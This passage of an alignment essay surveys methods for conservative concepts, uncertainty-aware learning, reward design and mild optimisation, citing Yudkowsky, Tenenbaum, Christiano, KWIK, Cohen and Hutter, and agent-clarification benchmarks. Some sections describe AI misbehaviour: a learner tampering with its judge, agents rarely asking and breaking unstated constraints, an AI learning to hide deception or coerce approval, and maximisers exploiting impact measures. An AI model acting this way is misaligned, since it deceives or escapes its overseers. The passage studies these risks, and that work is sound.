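The figure of 21 means that four odd numbers picked at random would all belong to the seven primes only about one time in 21. If the numbers were picked from the primes instead, this would happen every time. The three negatives don't affect the comparison, since none of the four concepts contains them, but they do rule out other concepts, such as "whole numbers from 3 to 19", which contains 4 and 14.

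Likelihood alone favours the bare list over the primes by about nine to one. But a Bayesian learner multiplies each likelihood by a *prior*, the probability it gave the concept before seeing any examples, and a prior that favours simple concepts can reverse the result. There are 27,405 ways to choose four numbers from 30. If the learner gives all these lists together the same prior as "primes from 3 to 19" and divides it equally among them, each list's prior is 27,405 times smaller than that of the primes, and the primes are favoured by about 2,900 to one.

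The same preference can also favour a concept that is too broad. "Odd numbers" needs no endpoints, so a learner might give it a prior 100 times that of "primes from 3 to 19". The broad concept would then be nearly five times as probable as the narrow one, despite the size principle. With eight random examples from the same seven primes, some of them repeats, the size principle's factor of 21 would become about 445, and the narrow concept would be more probable. The advantage from simplicity stays fixed as the data grow, so enough examples will overcome it.

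For quantities such as weight, the principle produces a gradual boundary. Suppose the possible concepts are ranges of weight, with a prior that favours no particular scale. If n examples span a range r, the probability that a new object at a distance d outside the range still belongs is:

(1 + d/r)^−(n−1)

If five example burritos weigh between 300 and 400 grams, a 450-gram burrito has about a 20 per cent probability of belonging to the same concept, and a one-gram burrito about 0.4 per cent. If 20 examples covered the same range, the probability for the 450-gram burrito would fall to about 0.05 per cent. This is roughly what a designer worried about edge instantiation would want, and it doesn't require anyone to rule out tiny burritos explicitly.

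People seem to generalise in a similar way. Tenenbaum showed six people dots on a screen, told them that the dots were random examples of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels, and asked them to draw the rectangle of all healthy levels. Their rectangles extended further beyond the dots when the dots were few or widely spread. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a second experiment, in which eight people saw examples of number concepts under 100. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted powers of two and rejected almost everything else, although "even numbers" also fitted. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they accepted numbers of about the same size. Where a rule existed, Tenenbaum writes, people chose roughly the most specific one that was also psychologically simple, which is very close to Yudkowsky's definition.

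### When the examples are not a random sample

Yudkowsky's list doesn't satisfy Tenenbaum's assumption, because the learner in his story chooses which numbers to ask about and the other person only answers yes or no. The answer for 13 would have been yes whether the concept was "odd numbers" or "primes from 3 to 19", so it does not favour either. The ratio falls from 21:1 to 1:1. The learner's choice then depends only on its prior, and a learner that prefers simple rules goes back to "all odd numbers".

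Psychologists call Tenenbaum's assumption *strong sampling* and the alternative, in which the choice of examples has nothing to do with the concept, *weak sampling*. Most real evidence lies between the two. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, describe a person who learns how strong beer is from four Australian beers, all with about 4.5 per cent alcohol. If these were independent random draws from all the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that beer is always between 4 and 5 per cent. But two of the four were the same brand, and all were the kind of beer that Australian pubs tend to serve, so the person should not be astonished by a Belgian beer at 8.5 per cent.

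Navarro and colleagues model this by supposing that each example has a probability θ of being a real random draw from the concept, and otherwise reveals nothing about the concept's size. With N possible objects altogether, the likelihood of one example becomes:

(1 − θ)/N + θ/s

For the number list, a θ of one half reduces the advantage of the primes over the odd numbers from 21 to about 10, and a θ of 0.2 reduces it to less than four. In experiments, most people generalised as if they believed in some mixture of this kind, though individuals differed greatly in how much weight they gave each assumption.

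A learner that wrongly assumes strong sampling will usually draw its concept too narrowly. If it has seen burritos from only one café, it will be less likely to accept burritos from anywhere else. This makes the system less useful, but it is much safer than accepting poison. A mislabelled example is more dangerous. If someone marked 9 as positive by accident, "primes from 3 to 19" would no longer fit, and the learner would have to widen its concept to include 9. Tenenbaum reports that the size principle can also help a learner detect wrong labels, because a positive far from all the others is suspicious, but only if the learner allows for mistakes by its teacher.

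There are two reasons to leave a number such as 21 out of a concept. The first is evidence that it doesn't belong, which the size principle provides only if the examples were at least partly random. The second is that wrongly including it could do far more harm than wrongly excluding it. The second reason is the one that matters for poison, and it holds however the examples were chosen, so the case for conservative concepts doesn't depend entirely on sampling.

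### Most specific hypotheses and one-class classifiers

Machine learning already had methods that stay close to positive examples. The oldest picks the smallest permitted concept that contains every positive example. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* treats this *most specific hypothesis* as a standard idea, and Tenenbaum calls the method MIN. For the five burritos, MIN accepts weights from 300 to 400 grams and rejects 401. It applies the size principle without a prior and commits to a single concept instead of weighing several. As examples accumulate, the Bayesian learner's judgments converge on MIN's.

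MIN's result depends on which concepts the designer permits. If arbitrary lists are allowed, MIN returns just the list of examples. If the only options are the first three concepts in the table, it returns the primes. The designer therefore has to build in a preference for simplicity beforehand by choosing which concepts to exclude. MIN also fits human judgements poorly. In the number experiment, its predictions accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in people's answers, against 91 per cent for the full Bayesian model, mainly because people go further beyond the examples than MIN does when they have little evidence.

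A *one-class classifier* also learns from positive examples alone. A common version estimates how densely the known examples cluster in each region of possible objects and accepts a new object if the density there is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the classifier more cautious. But Tenenbaum points out that the right threshold can differ between concepts by many orders of magnitude, and that finding it in a principled way requires negative examples.

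A density also combines every feature into one number, which can hide the feature that matters. Suppose a classifier measures 100 independent features of a burrito and adds up the squares of their distances from average, each in standard deviations. An ordinary burrito totals about 100, give or take 14. If the level of some toxin is four standard deviations above average, the expected total rises only to 115, which is unremarkable, even though fewer than one ordinary burrito in 10,000 would have that much of the toxin. Tenenbaum's rectangles avoid this because an object must fall within the accepted range on every dimension, but they can also exclude an object for being unusual on a harmless dimension.

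### Unusual plans

A narrow concept of the goal doesn't restrict how an agent reaches it. An agent that accepts only smiles on happy human heads might still grow the heads in a laboratory. Yudkowsky therefore adds *conservative planning*, which prefers plans whose steps resemble how people usually reach the goal, or plans similar to ones people have already approved. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy and cook ingredients rather than build nanomachines to assemble one. If a conservative planner in a video game had only seen human players run along the ground, it would carry a box across a room on foot even if it could fly.

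A plan made of familiar steps can still be harmful. In Yudkowsky's example, a conservative planner whose goal is to make people smile gives them existing drugs such as heroin but doesn't invent new ones. He values familiarity mainly as a backstop for other safeguards that might fail. Suppose an AI is assigned to paint cars pink, and the rule meant to limit its side effects has a loophole that allows it to turn all available matter into pink cars. That plan would involve taking stars apart, which is unlike anything in the AI's examples, so conservative planning could still rule it out. Conservative planning might also help with the context change that made the joke-telling system dangerous, because a planner that sticks to familiar methods might just keep telling jokes.

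An unusual plan is sometimes better, as when building the burrito with a nanomachine might have fewer side effects than any other method. Yudkowsky suggests that the system should *flag* the unusual step and show it to a person before acting. A system could therefore either avoid unusual steps altogether or plan freely and report them. Flagging keeps good new ideas available, but a person who doesn't understand nanomachines can't do much with the warning. Yudkowsky acknowledges that flagging has all the usual problems of having people check an AI's work.

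He also considers flagging plans that look ordinary but are special in another way. It would be suspicious, for example, if only one of all the conservative burritos had some further property that the search was selecting for. He isn't sure this idea can work, because any event that an AI plans is special at least in having been planned by the AI.

A later blog post, *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, suggests a mechanism for an AI that assembles plans out of familiar pieces, each with its own prediction of how much reward it will bring. If a plan has three pieces with predictions of 9, 8 and −5, an agent that averages them gets 4 and goes ahead, while an agent that takes the minimum gets −5 and rejects the plan. Under the minimum rule, a plan is acceptable only if no piece of it looks bad. Alternatively, the system could pause whenever its predictions conflict and let a person decide.

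The veto works only if doing nothing is always acceptable, because otherwise the agent has no safe choice when every plan contains a bad piece. According to the post, someone also has to set a threshold for how much disapproval blocks a plan. The agent may never act if mild disapproval is enough, but it may miss important warnings if only strong disapproval counts.

### Is it just a cautious classifier?

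In the discussion below Yudkowsky's page, a reader asked whether a conservative concept was simply the work of a classifier that avoids *false positives*, the objects it wrongly accepts. Another gave a formula. The classifier would minimise

100(1 − λ) × false positives + (1 − λ) × false negatives + λ × complexity

where both kinds of error are rates and λ sets the importance of simplicity. Wrongly accepting something costs 100 times as much as wrongly rejecting it. The commenter thought that if conservative concepts were anything more than this, the difference must lie in detecting ambiguity.

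Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description doesn't explain how to do it. A heavy penalty has no effect on errors that the training data can't reveal, as the number list shows. "Odd numbers" and "primes from 3 to 19" both classify the seven labelled numbers correctly, so the factor of 100 multiplies zero in both cases and the complexity term picks "odd numbers".

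The formula can do better if it counts expected errors on unlabelled numbers. Suppose the learner thinks the first three concepts in the table are equally likely. Then 7 certainly belongs, 9 has a probability of two thirds, and 21 has a probability of one third. If a false positive is 100 times as bad as a false negative, the learner should accept a number only when its probability exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. It accepts exactly the primes from 3 to 19. The calculation does not assume random sampling, so it also works for Yudkowsky's list as he presents it.

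The commenter was therefore largely right, provided that the classifier can estimate its own uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues suggest a similar definition, in which the conservative concept contains whatever the system classifies as unambiguously positive. A system could also use this uncertainty to decide when to ask a person for more labels. But the result still depends on which concepts the learner considers and how it weights them. If it didn't include primes among its candidate concepts, it would be certain that 9 belonged. If it gave the bare list equal weight with the other three, it would accept only the original four numbers. Yudkowsky worries that the examples may be ambiguous in ways that neither the designers nor the learner has noticed, and a penalty can't account for a possibility that is missing from the calculation.

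### "Definitely a burrito"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that narrow concepts needed special work. In a comment of 16 March 2016, he proposed that the AI should keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing possible (Christiano, 2016). Something can be extremely burrito-like under one meaning of the word and not a burrito under another, whereas an ordinary burrito qualifies under nearly all of them.

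Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that this would keep the AI close to its examples. Suppose the positive examples were fresh burritos and the negative ones were stale. The AI might then make something far fresher than any real burrito, unless one of its readings set a limit on freshness. It might also learn how people judge burritos, and produce a strange object whose appearance makes a person absolutely certain that it is a burrito.

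Three days later, Christiano (2016) made a more general argument. He felt hopeless about relying on the AI to extend the idea of a burrito to new cases as its designers intended. His argument instead concerns designers who have a process they can actually run that will decide, given enough time, whether an object is a burrito, with "burrito" defined as whatever passes. A learner earns reward when its products pass. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, using it is an easy way to earn reward, so ordinary training should lead the learner to it, and researchers would not have to build the caution in.

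Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judging machine that the AI couldn't tamper with and that no unknown poison could get past. Christiano answered that much depends on how capable the judge has to be. He agreed that building it looks hard if it must be enormously more capable than the burrito-maker, but he thought it probably needs to be only modestly more capable. If the judge examined just 1 per cent of the burritos, it could spend 50 times as much computation on each as the maker did and add only 50 per cent to the total computation. He did not think simply asking such a judge for a verdict was enough, and he described finding a strategy that lets the judge win as the biggest open problem in his approach.

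Christiano's argument is persuasive when a good judge exists, because a learner that loses reward for doubtful burritos has an incentive to stop making them. The argument is weaker for rare mistakes. If one burrito in 1,000 is bad and the judge checks one in 100, the judge catches a bad one about once in every 100,000 burritos. Reward also gives the learner no incentive to avoid a poison the judge can't detect. A conservative concept could still exclude that poison, as long as the original burritos were free of it and the learner represents the relevant chemistry. A designer could use both approaches, since they protect against different problems.

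### Screwdrivers and natural kinds

Taylor and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether "conservative" has a definite meaning. They imagine showing a system detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. They want a fairly average one. The simplest concept that fits the scans may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The smallest concept contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and since the system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, it may report that it can't make a screwdriver.

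The right concept must lie between these, but so do many wrong ones. One way to look for it is to train two systems against each other, with one making screwdrivers and the other trying to tell them from the genuine examples. Taylor and colleagues expect this to be too strict for complicated objects, because a system may be much better at noticing small differences than at eliminating them. If the system making screwdrivers doesn't have the exact shades of paint used in the examples, its screwdrivers will always fail. Another way is to find the important features of the examples and match only those. A different shade of paint would then not matter, but the method for finding important features has to leave out colour and keep length.

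The examples may not be enough to determine which features to keep. Suppose all 10,000 screwdrivers are between 10 and 40 centimetres long and come in five shades of paint. The system has never seen a one-millimetre screwdriver or one in a sixth shade. People know that the first is useless and the second is fine because they know what screwdrivers are for. A learner that is equally strict about every feature will reject both, and a more relaxed one may accept both.

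For this reason, Taylor and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a *natural kind*, a category whose members have something real in common. If they don't, "conservative" is just a name for whatever boundary people find sensible in each case, and no general method could find it.

Tenenbaum's experiments suggest that people are systematic when they choose a narrow, simple concept. After seeing four numbers, his eight participants mostly agreed on where to draw the line, even though unlimited other rules fitted, and one formula predicted their answers well. But Tenenbaum supplied the formula with 5,083 possible concepts, modelled on patterns in people's judgements of which numbers are similar. With a different set, the same formula would draw different boundaries. A machine that used it would make sensible screwdrivers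 only if it described them with roughly the features that matter to people.

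## The case for keeping several meanings open and asking

A conservative learner picks one narrow concept, even when its examples fit several. A learner could instead keep every concept that fits and ask a person about the cases on which those concepts disagree. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of finding these cases *inductive ambiguity identification*. The learner has to detect them without being prompted, and it should ask only when necessary because people have limited time to answer.

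### The photographs nobody took

Taylor and colleagues retell a version of the tank story in which a network had to distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. In its photographs, every American tank was under a cloudy sky and every Soviet tank was in sunshine.

| | Cloudy day | Sunny day |
|---|---|---|
| **American tank** | Labelled "American" | Never seen |
| **Soviet tank** | Never seen | Labelled "Soviet" |

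The story may well be false. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* calls it an old fable, and versions differ on whether the tanks stood in sun or cloud. But similar mistakes do happen. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that learned to sort microscope slides of different bugs with remarkable accuracy. It was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

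If only tank type and brightness matter, there are 16 possible concepts. The four that fit the photographs are "American", "cloudy", "American or cloudy" and "American and cloudy". The most conservative is "American and cloudy", which would reject an American tank in sunshine. Wrongly rejecting a burrito only wastes food, but an army that wrongly rejects a friendly tank may fire on it. A narrow concept helps only when wrongly accepting something is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. A learner that kept all four concepts would ask about an American tank in sunshine, and the answer would eliminate two of them. A second question, about a Soviet tank under cloud, would identify the right one.

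The learner also has to ask the right questions. Arbital describes a learner that has already settled on brightness and queries the user only to find where the boundary lies. It shows the user meaningless fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user labels them "not tanks", and the learner concludes that a picture must be very bright to show a tank.

One remedy on the same page is to generate random examples of the learned concept and compare them with the real positives. Random bright pictures would rarely contain a tank, but every real positive does. The comparison would therefore reveal a second possible concept. Another remedy is to block the concept already learned, train again and see whether a different rule also fits.

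A Bayesian classifier could represent the ambiguity with a variable for how much brightness matters. The photographs would leave this variable uncertain, so the classifier's prediction for an American tank in sunshine would also be uncertain. Taylor and colleagues think the right variables are hard to choose in practice. Ordinary neural networks tend to make overconfident predictions in such cases.

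### Learning that "knows what it knows"

A method called KWIK, short for "Knows What It Knows", turns the idea into a procedure. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced it in 2008. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk, presents it as a game:

1. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true.
2. In each round an input arrives, and the learner compares the predictions of all the hypotheses that have fitted so far.
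3. If the predictions agree to within a small tolerance, the learner gives an answer. It loses the game if the answer is wrong by more than that tolerance.
4. If they disagree, the learner outputs "I don't know" and sees the correct label. It then discards the hypotheses that don't fit.

The learner must avoid wrong answers while saying "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The simplest case has a finite set of hypotheses and error-free labels. The learner asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each label eliminates at least one of them. With 1,000 hypotheses, it asks at most 999 questions. It never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the true one is always among them. If the labels are partly random, it needs repeated labels, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

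KWIK is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner requests labels that will rule out hypotheses. A learner that can choose its examples might eliminate half of the 1,000 hypotheses with each question and finish after about ten. But the usual guarantees for active learning assume either very simple hypotheses or new cases from the same source as the training data. Taylor and colleagues point out that the second assumption would fail if the Soviets learned of the classifier and began disguising their tanks. KWIK's guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the inputs.

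It is also stricter than *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. That isn't good enough if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

KWIK's main practical limit is that a learner with a rich set of hypotheses has to ask too many questions. In the world of ten objects described earlier, four labels leave 64 possible concepts. Half of them include any given one of the other six objects and half exclude it, so a KWIK learner that considered all 64 would have to ask about every remaining object and would never predict anything. Efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses or linear rules with few variables. Taylor and colleagues leave the extension to neural networks as an open problem.

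The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be in the set. Suppose the tank classifier's hypotheses include "cloudy" and "dark background" but not "American". Both hypotheses reject an American tank on a bright day, so the classifier gives the wrong answer without asking. MIRI acknowledges that a learner's hypotheses must be small enough to fit inside it, so none of them will match the real universe exactly. An "agnostic" version of KWIK allows for some errors of this kind, but according to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules.

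MIRI explored a weaker requirement called a *grain of truth*:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k, for every rule f

Here Q is the probability the learner initially gives a rule, and P is the probability it would give that rule from an ideal starting point. The learner's probabilities may be wrong, but each must be at least 1/k of the ideal one. MIRI's early results suggested that such a learner could avoid catastrophic mistakes in at least some settings, though the work was unfinished.

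### Agreement as a conservative concept

This procedure also gives a conservative concept of the kind Taylor and colleagues suggested, because the unambiguous positives are the cases that all the remaining hypotheses accept. If the hypotheses for Yudkowsky's number list are "odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19", the unambiguous positives are again the primes from 3 to 19, and the learner asks about numbers such as 9 and 21.

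If a person says that 9 belongs, that answer rules out the hypothesis about primes, and the unambiguous positives expand to all the odd numbers from 3 to 19. A concept that starts narrow can therefore grow, with a person approving each extension.

Requiring the hypotheses to agree protects against poison even if no poisoned burrito appears in the training data. The hypotheses "burrito" and "burrito that is not poisonous" give different answers for a poisoned burrito, so the system won't treat it as safe. But this protection fails if no hypothesis rules out a particular poison, and a strong search may find the objects that all the hypotheses misclassify. Adding hypotheses reduces this risk but leaves fewer objects on which they all agree.

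### The most probable burrito

Requiring unanimity gives an improbable hypothesis the same veto as a probable one. Christiano proposes making the thing that is most likely to be a burrito. This weights each meaning of "burrito" by its probability instead, so an improbable meaning has little influence even if it matters a great deal.

Suppose the system assigns a 95 per cent probability that the person meant "looks and tastes like a burrito" and a 5 per cent probability that they meant "looks and tastes like a burrito and is safe to eat". An ordinary burrito has a 90 per cent chance of qualifying under either meaning, because its shape is a little odd. A perfectly shaped burrito with a toxic preservative is certain to qualify under the first meaning and fail under the second. The toxic burrito has a 95 per cent chance of being what the person meant, against 90 per cent for the ordinary one,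 so Christiano's rule picks the toxic one. A rule that judges each burrito by its lowest chance of qualifying under either meaning picks the ordinary one, because its lowest chance is 90 per cent and the toxic burrito's is zero.

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in his reply. He allowed that a system imaginative enough to consider many hypotheses might be conservative if it tried to satisfy all of them well, but noted that this might differ from maximising the probability averaged over them. He also suspected that building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far beyond human ability. Christiano had already conceded that his method needs a good distribution over meanings, and he thought Yudkowsky's did too. In the example, 5 per cent is far too low a probability that a person wants food to be safe. At 20 per cent, Christiano's rule would pick the ordinary burrito.

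### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case reasoning to a reward function that somebody has written. It treats the function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind. A robot would normally treat its reward function as the definition of success.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so her reward tells the robot to arrive quickly and keep off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered. Let w̃ be the reward she wrote, w\* the reward she really has in mind, and M the environment she wrote it for. The model assumes that:

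P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. This means she is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she expects. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

Alice's test environment, M, contains no lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains what she wrote as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward. If M had contained lava and the robot had crossed it, the same reward would have been evidence that she didn't mind. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One of these treats her reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour in M.

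Uncertainty about the value of lava makes no difference if the robot just maximises its expected reward. Suppose a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is zero, so the robot takes a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. The worst value is −10, so the robot goes around.

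"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in simulated grid worlds called Lavaland. The training maps contained 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps included 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that took the reward literally could mistake the lava for its goal, while a robot that used the method headed for the target that both sensors recognised.

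A harder version gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. When Alice's reward came directly from these measurements, the results were close to those of the simple tests. When the reward came from a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier sometimes classified lava as a target.

The experiments used simulated designers and rewards that were weighted sums of features. The method needs to give some probability to a reward close to the true one, an assumption like KWIK's. It also avoids good surprises, since a robot that steers around unfamiliar lava will also steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

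### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a rule for handing control to someone else. They prove theorems about an idealised agent and report no experiments. The agent considers many models of the world, each predicting observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. If β is 0.95, the agent is "95 per cent pessimistic". It follows the plan whose expected reward is highest under the worst of these models.

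A pessimistic agent avoids experiments, so it also has a mentor, such as a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward this mentor would earn in this world. If that reward beats the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

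Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before and that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most:

(1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, both models predict the same observations, so the second stays exactly c times as probable as the first. If β is high enough, the second model remains among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan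 or defers.

This works even if nobody has thought of the event. The theorem excludes unfamiliar consequences, much as the example burritos excluded unfamiliar objects.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose w is 1/100 and describing the event takes ten extra bits. If each bit halves a model's initial probability, c is about 1/1,000. At β = 0.95 the bound is about 5,000, which guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the risk below 1 per cent, β must be about 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with a much higher probability for the true model. If that raised w to 1/2, β would need to be only about 0.999995.

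The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, though heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the mentor has made both choices before.

However, the theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent is as cautious about an unprecedented cure as about an unprecedented disaster. The mentor has to try something new first, and the agent is only as safe as the mentor's choices. The agent's set of models must also include the true world, and exact calculation is feasible only when these models are very simple.

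### Whether current agents ask

All these methods need a system that notices when its instructions leave something open. A reader of Arbital's page doubted that this was the hard part. The reader argued that a fairly sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed classifications, so the problem was getting the system to care. The reply was that we can't assume a system can make such predictions while it is still learning what a "user" is or what a user wants.

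Experiments with language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, give some support to this case. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should act on one and refuse or ask on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at holding back. Some agents noticed the problem too late, for example by cancelling a flight before finding that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

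Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed or blurred different parts of the instructions for 48 tasks. They tested five models, each in four *harnesses* (software that connects a model to its tools). The table shows some of their results as percentages of runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and obeyed its constraints.

| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
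|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent that doesn't know its goal usually gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. If it knows the goal but is missing a constraint, it can keep working, just as the burrito learner could sort its examples without the words "and not poisonous". Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked when the constraints were unclear. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in about 9 to 11 per cent of runs in three of the harnesses and 27 per cent in the fourth.

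The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked one, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of that run with the same agent's average under complete instructions. The zero for missing constraints comes from a severe test, which counts breaches of rules that nobody had told the agent about. The result for vague constraints is more worrying, because those agents had some warning.

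Telling a model to ask doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. They propose training with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches the model to ask useful questions. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly has an agent ask only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools. When two meanings are equally likely, a question yields one bit of information if its answer separates them, and none if the answer would be the same under both.

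These methods make questions more efficient, but someone has to label the training requests as ambiguous or clear. If the labellers miss an ambiguity, the model learns to go ahead without asking.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Asking works best when unfamiliar cases are rare and a person can judge them. A system that transforms its surroundings may meet such cases constantly. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, therefore wants AI systems to extend their concepts sensibly instead of stopping. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses *model splintering* to describe situations where the features behind a goal no longer occur together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal to those situations.

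Armstrong's simplest example has pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". An AI earns reward for happy pictures. If it gains the ability to change the words, it can write "happy" across an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that expression and text no longer match, and to generate a separate candidate reward for each. The AI or a person can then choose between them.

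There may be far too many candidate meanings. Armstrong describes images in which one handwritten digit sits above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could use hundreds, because each curve of each digit is enough to separate the two classes. Unlabelled images can narrow the choice. If the AI sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, while the curves within each digit still vary together. Likewise, from unlabelled photographs of American tanks in sunshine, the classifier could learn that its two explanations can give different answers, but not which one the army meant.

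Some concepts extend to new cases in an obvious way. A car in a new colour is still a car, and physicists kept the concept of energy, in a modified form, after relativity. Other concepts split, as the everyday idea of temperature did when it led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels. Armstrong also cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which he considers a successful extension even though it contradicts what the original writers intended.

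He thinks an AI trained on videos of happy people could find the intended goal fairly easily. The hypothesis "make videos like these" fits the data best, but "make actual people happy" isn't much more complicated for an AI that understands the world. If designers can rule out the first, the second may be the next candidate. He hasn't proved this, and his mathematical framework allows for cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where there are too many options and mistakes are too harmful. He thinks the question should be settled mainly by experiment.

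### Correcting desires or freezing them

An AI that keeps learning what people want may also learn to exploit the way they express it. Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025) considers a hypothetical brain-like AI in which one learning process improves its understanding of the world and another adjusts its desires to match a reward function. With more training, the desires fit the reward function more closely, including its mistakes. If people's approval is part of the reward, the AI may come to want approval obtained by force. This is a danger for any system that treats a person's answers as reward, because it can gain by controlling the answers.

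Engineers could stop adjusting the AI's desires before this happens. That would work if the AI learned the intended desire before the exploitative one, but Byrnes doubts it would learn them in that order. People show annoyance when they catch somebody misleading them, so he expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading". If so, stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

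Freezing an AI's desire can cause problems even if the desire is good. Suppose engineers make "human flourishing" the AI's strongest desire and prevent any further change. The AI's concept of flourishing is a bundle of associations, and new technology may create situations that fit some of them but not others. A person would think it over and consult their own moral feelings. Byrnes argues that an AI without such feelings might choose almost at random, reject every option or replace the concept with new ones it doesn't care about. The frozen desire may also depend on accidents of training, such as the order in which the AI acquired its desires.

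Byrnes offers no solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison", but he sees a partial model in human compassion. In his account, people learn compassion in the presence of others and keep it when those people are absent, because the brain updates this part of its motivation only under certain conditions. An AI designer might similarly allow some corrections and block others, but would then have to decide which human responses are trustworthy enough to learn from.

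A reader objected that models such as Claude already reason in detail about unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions learned from human culture, and that people also owe much of their morality to culture rather than instinct. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection. He argues that strange scenarios in a conversation aren't new to a language model, because its training text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. If he is right, good answers about imagined futures are weak evidence of how such a model would extend its concepts to situations nobody has written about.

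## The case for searching less hard

A system with a cautious concept, or a cautious reading of its reward, can still search at full strength within it. Mild optimisation limits the search and leaves the goal imperfect. *Soft optimizer*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, while a maximiser keeps painting cars to make success slightly more certain, much as the cauldron agent built extra machines.

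A maximiser penalised for side effects would still search hard. It would try to reduce the measured side effects down to the twentieth decimal place, and would find any flaw in the measure along the way. The entry treats mildness and low impact as complementary, since a mild optimiser is less likely to find the flaws in an imperfect measure of impact.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

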